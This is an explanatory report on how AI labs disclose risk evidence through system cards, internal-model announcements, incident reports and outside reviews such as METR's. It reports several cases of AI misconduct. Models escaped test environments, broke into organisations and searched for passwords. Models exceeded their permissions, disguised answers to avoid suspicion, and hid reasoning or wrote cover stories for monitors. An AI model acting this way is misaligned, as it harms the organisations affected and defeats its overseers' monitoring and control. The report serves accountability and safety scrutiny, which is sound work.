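The same two companies lead in every column, but no column measures whether a company's ratings are correct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

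### Three models that came out before their reports

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without a system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free on 25 March and published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

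The label did little to limit the risk, since anyone could use the model, which Google advertised as its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the missing model card appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and added more detail at the end of the month.

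On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had signed at the Seoul summit (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI published the lawmakers' open letter, which asked Google to set a timeline for releasing safety reports on future models. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

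Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, had gone through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. This addresses whether the model was tested, but the lawmakers had complained that the public did not see the results in time. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline, so it is debatable whether Google broke them. Still, a report meant to justify a release is much less useful if it appears three weeks later.

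OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it said the model was no more intelligent than o3, for which it had published a card.

This is a reasonable argument. If a stronger model is below a danger threshold, a weaker one from the same company is probably below it too. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so readers could not compare the two when GPT-4.1 was released. Half a page giving both models' scores would have been enough to support the claim.

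xAI's omission was harder to defend. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release in public. They worked for competitors, but their own employers did publish such reports. xAI released a card in August, about six weeks after the model, and does not appear to have explained the delay.

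That month xAI also replaced its draft framework with a final version that dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, such as finding that the tests were poor measures of danger. But a company that removes a limit its newest model has just exceeded needs to explain why, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the model is acceptable or the standard was weakened.

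Google and OpenAI each avoided publishing a card by deciding that its model belonged to a category that did not need one. California's law has made this harder since January 2026 by requiring large developers to publish their report by the time they release a new frontier model.

### What the other developers publish now

OpenAI and Anthropic publish unusually detailed reports. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found in seven other developers' reports. The Institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so later models may have fuller reports.

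| Developer and model | Biological and chemical | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the critical level | Reached the early-warning level but not the critical one | Below the critical level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk before safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate risk | Included under loss of control, rated moderate or lower |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test scores but no rating | Test scores but no rating | Nothing |
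| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Nothing | One score, presented as a measure of skill | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers all its danger levels in about one page and refers readers to a longer report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details. This avoids repetition if the tests have not changed, but readers have to work out which statements still apply to the new model.

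The rating for AI research is also based on only a few tasks. Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that each take a person several hours, but left out two because they require internet access. It treated Gemini's low average on the other five as evidence that the model was unlikely to speed up AI research meaningfully. Five tasks can support this conclusion if the scores are very low, but they would be weak evidence about a model near the limit.

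Meta has improved the most. In the 2025 Stanford index, which assessed Meta's Llama 4, four companies had published risk results with their models, and Meta was not one of them. For Muse Spark, released in April 2026, Meta published a safety and preparedness report that has more than 50 pages on biological, chemical and cyber risks and loss of control. Meta concluded that it could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack.

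Meta's final rating describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI's "High" describes what the model can do without them. A model that Meta rates "moderate" may therefore be as capable as one that OpenAI rates "High". To check Meta's rating, a reader has to assess the safeguards as well as the tests. One of the institute's reviewers complained that Meta does not disclose its thresholds.

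xAI's card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, compares the model's scores with those of other models but assigns no risk level. It describes the results in biology as broadly similar to those of Grok 4 and other leading models. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had been treating its own leading models as High in biology since July. If Grok 4.1 really was similar, the comparison is an argument for stronger safeguards.

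Chinese companies may test for these dangers even though they haven't published reports. Outside readers, however, can't learn anything from unpublished assessments. China has no binding national rule that requires such tests for the most advanced models, but it requires companies to assess the security of public AI services and register them with the authorities. The institute suggests that companies may lack voluntary commitments partly because they deal with the government instead of addressing the public.

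DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed them but had not published a framework when SaferAI made its assessment. Neither had Mistral, a French signatory, so China's political system can't be the whole explanation.

DeepSeek also releases the weights of its models, the numbers that make them work, so anyone with enough computing power can run the missing tests. This makes a report easier to replace than one for a closed model. But DeepSeek cannot recall the weights if the tests reveal a danger, so it matters more to assess the models before release.

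Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, does not appear in the Stanford, SaferAI or Future of Life Institute rankings. Its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 contains a short section on attempts to make the model produce harmful material, but no rating of the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research.

### When the results do not support the conclusion

A report can include many test results and still give little reason to believe its rating. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers who later scored three reports against the STREAM standard, described an example in November 2024. OpenAI had concluded that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Righetti looked at three of the tests behind this conclusion:

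- On questions about laboratory procedures, the model did at least as well as experts, which OpenAI had not made clear.
- On practical know-how, the model scored well and OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.
- On planning work with DNA, the model did worse than experts, but the experts had tools that the model lacked.

None of these results ruled out the danger. Righetti argued that readers had to take OpenAI's word for its conclusion, because the published results were just as compatible with the opposite one. He did not claim that o1-preview was dangerous, and OpenAI may well have been right.

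Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, extended this criticism to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in June 2025. He argued that their models often did well on tests for dangerous abilities, but the companies rarely explained why such results meant the models were safe. He also thought weak elicitation made the scores too low. One of his examples was OpenAI's card for o3, which described the company's models as close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The card did not state what result would show that a model had reached that point.

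Labs have partly answered such criticism by claiming less. In 2025, for example, they began to give precautionary ratings. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be confident whether a model has passed its threshold for known weapons. OpenAI now also provides more context, such as the comparison in its GPT-5.5 card between the model's answers about laboratory procedures and those of 19 people with doctorates.

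The labs' other defence is that they judge the evidence as a whole. Readers can check that judgement only if the labs' experts explain what they saw. Anthropic partly explained this for Claude Opus 4.7, reporting that its specialists found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak at tasks that required new approaches, and too confident that difficult steps would work.

Anthropic used these observations to argue that Opus 4.7 was below its threshold for new weapons. It also noted that the model did worse than Claude Mythos Preview on two biological design tasks. The second argument is weaker because it supports the rating only if readers already accept that Mythos Preview was below the threshold too.

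One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel found that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to test. A report can therefore leave out an important danger even if it is convincing about all the ones it covers.

### Does a longer report help?

The Future of Life Institute listed the pages on which each company covers biology, cyberattack and AI research: about 56 for Meta, 34 for Anthropic, 17 for OpenAI, ten for Google DeepMind across two documents, and two for xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta received a D+ despite having the most pages. The comparison is rough because the grade also reflects outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. It suggests that two pages are too few, but that going beyond about ten does not reliably improve the grade.

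Some of the extra pages have no bearing on the rating. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 devotes about 19 pages to automated AI research, including results on tasks such as speeding up programs and training language models. According to the institute's notes, Anthropic did not use those results to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, so a reader who verified them would not have checked the reasons for the rating. Anthropic relied instead on the pace at which its models were improving and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with staff and observations of their work.

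An important advantage of long reports is that they contain evidence the lab did not connect to its own conclusion. For example, OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could hide its abilities weakened the case for its biology rating, but they appeared in a different part of the card. A ten-page summary might well have left them out. Specialists can use such evidence, but a customer or official with a few days to decide whether to use a model is unlikely to find it.

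Comparing reports is harder still because companies organise them differently. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and the documentation of five leading models, and found 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They propose that developers publish 20 to 30 essential facts in a common format that software can read.

For risk classifications, such a form could list the rating in each area, the tests that decided it, the scores and the results that would have changed it. It would fill a page or two at the front of the report, and specialists could consult the rest as evidence. Mamirov and colleagues recognise that companies might write to suit the scoring system instead of being more open. A standard form carries the same risk, but an empty box next to "results that would have changed the rating" would at least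 be easier to notice than an omission in a 300-page report.

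## What is made public about models that are not released?

Labs publish most of their risk evidence when they release a model, so the public learns little about models that only a lab's own staff use. In autumn 2026, some of the most capable models in existence were internal ones. One at OpenAI produced hundreds of mathematical papers. At Anthropic, an internal version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The mathematics is public, but neither company published a risk classification with it.

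A model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves could copy it and run it without safeguards. The model could also act against its instructions, for instance by sabotaging code or safety tests, and it may have far more access on a lab's own network than a customer would allow. If it speeds up research enough, the lab may build a more dangerous successor before outsiders have read a report on the current model.

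The main rules don't make most information about unreleased models public. California receives summaries of labs' assessments of internal use but keeps them confidential, and the EU's model report is due only when a company puts the model on the market. Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to an exception, because they don't depend on a model's release.

OpenAI gave internal deployment its own section in the GPT-6.2 system card. Writing in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes it as a statement that staff had been using the models under controls similar to those for customers. The section was published too late for outsiders to influence that internal use.

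### The case for reporting before release

In June 2025, METR argued for disclosure beyond system cards. A system card covers one product at the time of its release, but the danger from internal use depends on a lab's most capable system and on what staff let it do. A lab could report on that danger at regular intervals, whether or not it was releasing a new product.

Labs have several reasons to resist publishing reports on unreleased models. A model in training changes from week to week, so a report may describe a version that no longer exists. Writing the report would often take time from the people building the safeguards. A description of how the lab monitors its agents could also help a thief, or the agents themselves, get around the monitoring.

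Labs also worry about rivals, and an episode from September 2026 supports this concern. According to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*, OpenAI sped up its work on a famous problem about the motion of fluids after hearing that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a related question. If word of unpublished research can speed up a competitor's work, a detailed report might too.

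These are good reasons to keep training methods and the weak points of monitoring secret, and sometimes to delay a report, but they are weaker reasons to withhold the rating or the fact that the lab has not yet reached one. OpenAI showed with its August warning about Astra, which it had not yet released, that a lab can publish its doubts within a day. The competitive argument is also much weaker once a lab has announced what an internal model achieved, because rivals then know that the model exists and roughly how good it is.

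### Claude Mythos Preview: a long report on a restricted model

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although it did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Mythos Preview was therefore not purely internal, and its outside users needed to know its limits. Anthropic warned them not to let the model work unsupervised where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

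The card also reports what went wrong while staff were using earlier versions, which labs rarely do. The Decoder describes three of the incidents. One version escaped from a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. In another, the model came across the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden route, then tried to make its own answer look less exact to avoid suspicion. In a third, it searched running programs for passwords to messaging services and to the system that stores source code.

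Anthropic reported that such behaviour was rarer in the final version than in its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far. It also said that the consequences are worse when a more capable model misbehaves. Readers can't verify that the behaviour was rarer without knowing how many hours of use Anthropic examined for each model. The incidents are still useful because they show what the model did with real access to a company's systems, which a weapons test doesn't measure.

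Outside specialists can check some of Anthropic's claims about the model's cyberattack abilities, because the company described individual flaws that the model had found. These include one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and another in FreeBSD that is listed in the public register of software flaws. Specialists can't confirm Anthropic's total of thousands of serious flaws, because publishing details of the unrepaired ones would be dangerous.

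Developers outside Anthropic had noticed a similar trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until a sudden change about a month earlier. His experience makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but he was describing AI tools in general.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a short explanation

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and permissions, or for how it told users about the work it had done.

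Jain described a trade-off behind the first failing. A model that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, but one that always finds a way forward may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models. The quoted remarks help explain the problem, but readers still don't know how often the model exceeded its permissions, what standard OpenAI had set, or how the released GPT-6 Astra performed on the same tests.

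A risk classification would not have revealed the problem either, because a model can have the same rating as its predecessor in all three areas that OpenAI tracks and still be much worse at respecting limits. That fault matters at least as much inside the lab, where agents work on code and experiments. Jain's remarks covered the bar for release to users, but not whether staff would go on using GPT-6.1 Astra or under what restrictions.

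Keeping such explanations short is defensible. If a lab had to write a full system card for every model it abandoned, it would have a motive to abandon models quietly, or to release a doubtful one once the paperwork was done. But a few lines reporting how GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra did on the deciding tests would have taken OpenAI little effort and let readers judge how strict the standard was.

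### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI released the first public result from its mathematics model on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down in finite time. The model produced a proof that it can.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra and said it had been in training since 28 August. So the model solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics within eleven days of starting training. A report timed to its release would have missed this period.

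The announcement's only statement about safety was that the roughly 10,000 agents involved had worked under strict monitoring and isolation. This mattered because OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment in July. The 10,000 agents produced about 300 billion tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than a thousand years to read it all, so software must have done most of the monitoring. To assess the safeguards, an outsider would need to know how often that software missed deliberate violations in tests and whether it raised any alarms during the run.

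On 6 October OpenAI published many more results from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection has 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many proofs, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups, and estimates of the computing power used. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The announcement contained no risk rating and no results from dangerous-capability tests, though OpenAI wrote that it was working to release the model "responsibly".

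The collection is an incomplete measure even of mathematical ability. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing the 722 papers by the 4,000 problems doesn't give a success rate, because several papers can concern one problem and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor answers. OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the model's name.

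Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September had urged labs to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI disclosed the computing power but not the prompts. The risk of misuse is a poor reason to withhold them, since a request to prove a theorem wouldn't help a criminal. The prompts may have commercial value if they contain techniques that improved the model's performance.

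Outside readers can use a computer to check the proofs that OpenAI wrote in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The other proofs need human readers, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain errors. The advisory group had not endorsed the findings when the papers came out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will publish corrections as new versions and keep the old versions public. The same practice would help readers of system cards.

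### An internal Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had published mathematics from an unreleased model before. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 10 August 2026) reported that a "research version" of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that certain points, called zeros, of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic published the paper with a Lean proof, and two outside experts examined it.

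Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude. Anthropic's forecast was not necessarily wrong, since the proof may rest on different ideas, but the 102-day gap shows how quickly a description of an internal model's abilities can go out of date.

The November result came out in a less orderly way. Alpöge posted a four-page note on his own website with a link to the code. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that he had messaged Anthropic's chief executive a few days earlier to ask about making the result public. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the note did not identify the version of Claude, which later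 reports described as internal. Outsiders can't tell whether it was the August version or a stronger one, and the note came with no evidence about the model's risks.

The proof quickly received a thorough independent check. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for a person to read. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to test whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Even then, the code might prove a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about, or the kernel might contain a mistake.

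Volunteers checked both the theorem's statement and its proof within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. They used two independent tools to compare the statement with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They then ran an inert copy of the proof through several checkers, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. Different people had written the checkers in different programming languages, so the same mistake was unlikely to occur in all of them. Everything passed, and the communities certified the proof as correct.

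On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the Riemann hypothesis proof that was about 76,000 lines long, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). By December, no journal had published a complete account that people could follow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

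None of the checkers needed access to Claude, because a formal proof contains everything required to test it, no matter who or what wrote it. But a claim that a model is safe to use inside a company depends on how hard the testers tried, whether the model hid anything and what access it had, and no program can confirm those things from a published file.

The proof also doesn't show how much Claude did alone. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts failed or how much computing power the successful one took. The result shows that a skilled mathematician could do something extraordinary with this model, which is a reason to ask what it could do in other areas but doesn't answer that question.

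The next table compares the four cases. Only the restricted model came with substantial risk evidence.

| Model | Results published | Risk evidence published | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test scores and descriptions of some software flaws | A 244-page system card, including incidents from internal use | Specialists can examine the disclosed flaws; the total number and the internal incidents rest on Anthropic's word |
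| GPT-6.1 Astra | None in OpenAI's explanation | A short statement naming two failings | Impossible from the statement alone |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | The Navier–Stokes proof and 722 manuscripts | A mention of monitoring and isolation | Computers can check the Lean proofs; other results need human review |
| Internal Claude used by Alpöge | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | None with the proof | Several independent checkers accepted the proof; they did not test the model |

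### How long the public waited to hear about incidents

Incidents during testing and internal use also show how much labs disclose, and how soon. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and made the break-in public on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published its detailed report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and METR and the safety organisation Redwood published reviews the same day.

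Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Associated Press dated those incidents to the summer.

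The delay before 20 July was a failure of detection, and much of the time after it went into an investigation. An account written in the first few hours may be wrong, but an organisation that an agent has broken into needs to know at once so that it can change its passwords and look for damage without waiting for a finished analysis. If labs gave the dates when each incident began, when staff noticed it and when those affected heard about it, readers could tell poor monitoring from slow disclosure.

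### What staff told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates.

According to these people, the models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some of the sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

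An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson is quoted addressing the claim about hidden reasoning.

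The article doesn't give the number of sources at each company or how many of them had seen the tests themselves. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. The article doesn't identify the models that hid their reasoning or report how often they did. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that it contains no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

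The Axios article's sources may have stayed anonymous because staff who speak openly could lose their jobs, and published evidence supports parts of their account. OpenAI reported in the GPT-6.2 card that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its permissions. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had publicly quoted a line from the chief executive's essay that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The article is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both labs, but weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model is.

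One proposal in that dispute is to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which Mills says people at both companies have discussed. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also widen the reporting gap, because labs usually publish a system card when they release a model. The public might then learn less about the models that most worry staff than about other models. Another option is to offer outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. A lab would then have users who needed a report, as with Mythos Preview.

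OpenAI's mathematics model shows what the first option could look like. On 24 November, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, Axios still described the model as unreleased. By then mathematicians had hundreds of the model's papers to check. The announcements of those results contained only one sentence of information for safety researchers, about monitoring and isolation.

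## How can outsiders check evidence that is not published?

A lab can show unpublished evidence to an outside reviewer who is allowed to tell the public what they concluded. These arrangements grew quickly in 2026. The public learned through one of them that Anthropic had been less certain in private about its AI research threshold than in its published report. But readers have to trust the reviewer, whom the lab usually chooses.

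| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who pays | Who may publish | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test by an external evaluator | The model, sometimes with safeguards off, and selected information about it | The evaluator, a government or the lab | The evaluator or the lab, depending on the contract | Scores and the evaluator's interpretation |
| Review of an unredacted report | The lab's full argument, and answers to questions | The reviewer or the lab | The reviewer, after the lab has made redactions | Whether an informed reader agrees |
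| Confidential report to a government | What the law requires the lab to send | The lab writes it, and taxpayers fund the officials who read it | The government, within secrecy rules | Very little, unless officials act |
| Required audit | What the law lets the auditor demand | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Anything from a pass mark to a full report |
| Evaluator embedded in the lab | Internal tools, documents and staff | The evaluator or the lab | The evaluator, with limited redactions under the best terms | An independent account, with gaps where the lab removed something |

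### Tests by external evaluators

External evaluators test a model on their own tasks, so they don't have to rely on the lab's scores. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts on a simulated company network. This supports OpenAI's Critical rating of the model for cyberattack.

Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate from about 74% to 100% (the exact 95% interval). The model is therefore reliable on that network, but the result is weak evidence of how many real companies it could break into, and Irregular had seen no success against fully protected targets. A perfect score also can't show how much harder a network the model could have handled.

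What a test can reveal depends on what the lab gives the tester. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates this into access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines the three into levels, shown here in shortened form.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
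|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters | Basic facts about training data, and the lab's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on the evaluator's data, and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also a detailed description of the lab's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in ability |
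| AL3 | Also inspect the model's internal workings in full | Also complete internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the evaluation |

Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 300 times has only about a 3% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. AL2 also allows further training, which can bring out hidden abilities.

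Deeper access creates security risks. A skilled evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from its output probabilities. An evaluator's notes on how to get around the safeguards would be valuable to a criminal. Someone who works with several labs may also carry knowledge between them. Attackers may also target the evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

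Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks. A lab can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use selected tools remotely, or it can have them work on site with temporary accounts and log everything they open. They consider AL2 clearly achievable, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried the full internal access of AL3 on a closed model. They based their levels on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

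Time is often the tightest limit on outside testing. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time to run prepared tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period may delay a release, and the lab may change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply.

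An evaluator can also ask the lab to vouch for facts when it won't share the evidence. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. This takes a lab very little effort and reveals no secrets. The evaluator still has to take the lab's word, but the answers are specific and recorded, so a lab that gave a false one would be lying on the record.

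### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

An outsider can examine the lab's argument instead of testing the model. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR found that the redactions were justified on balance, which nobody could have judged from the public version alone.

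METR also read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

The next review, in May 2026, was more critical. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated AI research in its February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Redactions can't have been the whole problem, because METR had read the five redacted passages. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had also seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

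In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the August report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method in this review but agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens this kind of evidence, because readers never learn about a review that a lab has blocked. A pilot with several labs in early 2026 had a similar weakness. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without the public knowing. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had not designed the pilot to provide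 robust accountability.

### A disagreement over the AI research threshold

METR's most in-depth published assessment of a lab came out in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

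METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

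Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was that research was going just under twice as fast. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

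METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

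Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it was not false. But it left out doubt about the rating itself, and a rival would have learned very little from that doubt about how to build a better model. The review was useful because METR could compare the public and private versions.

The public can check only part of METR's own work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

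Anthropic's reason for withholding the details was that they could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap and make the risks worse.

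This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a less convincing reason to hide the size of an effect. Outsiders can't tell how much of each Anthropic removed. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

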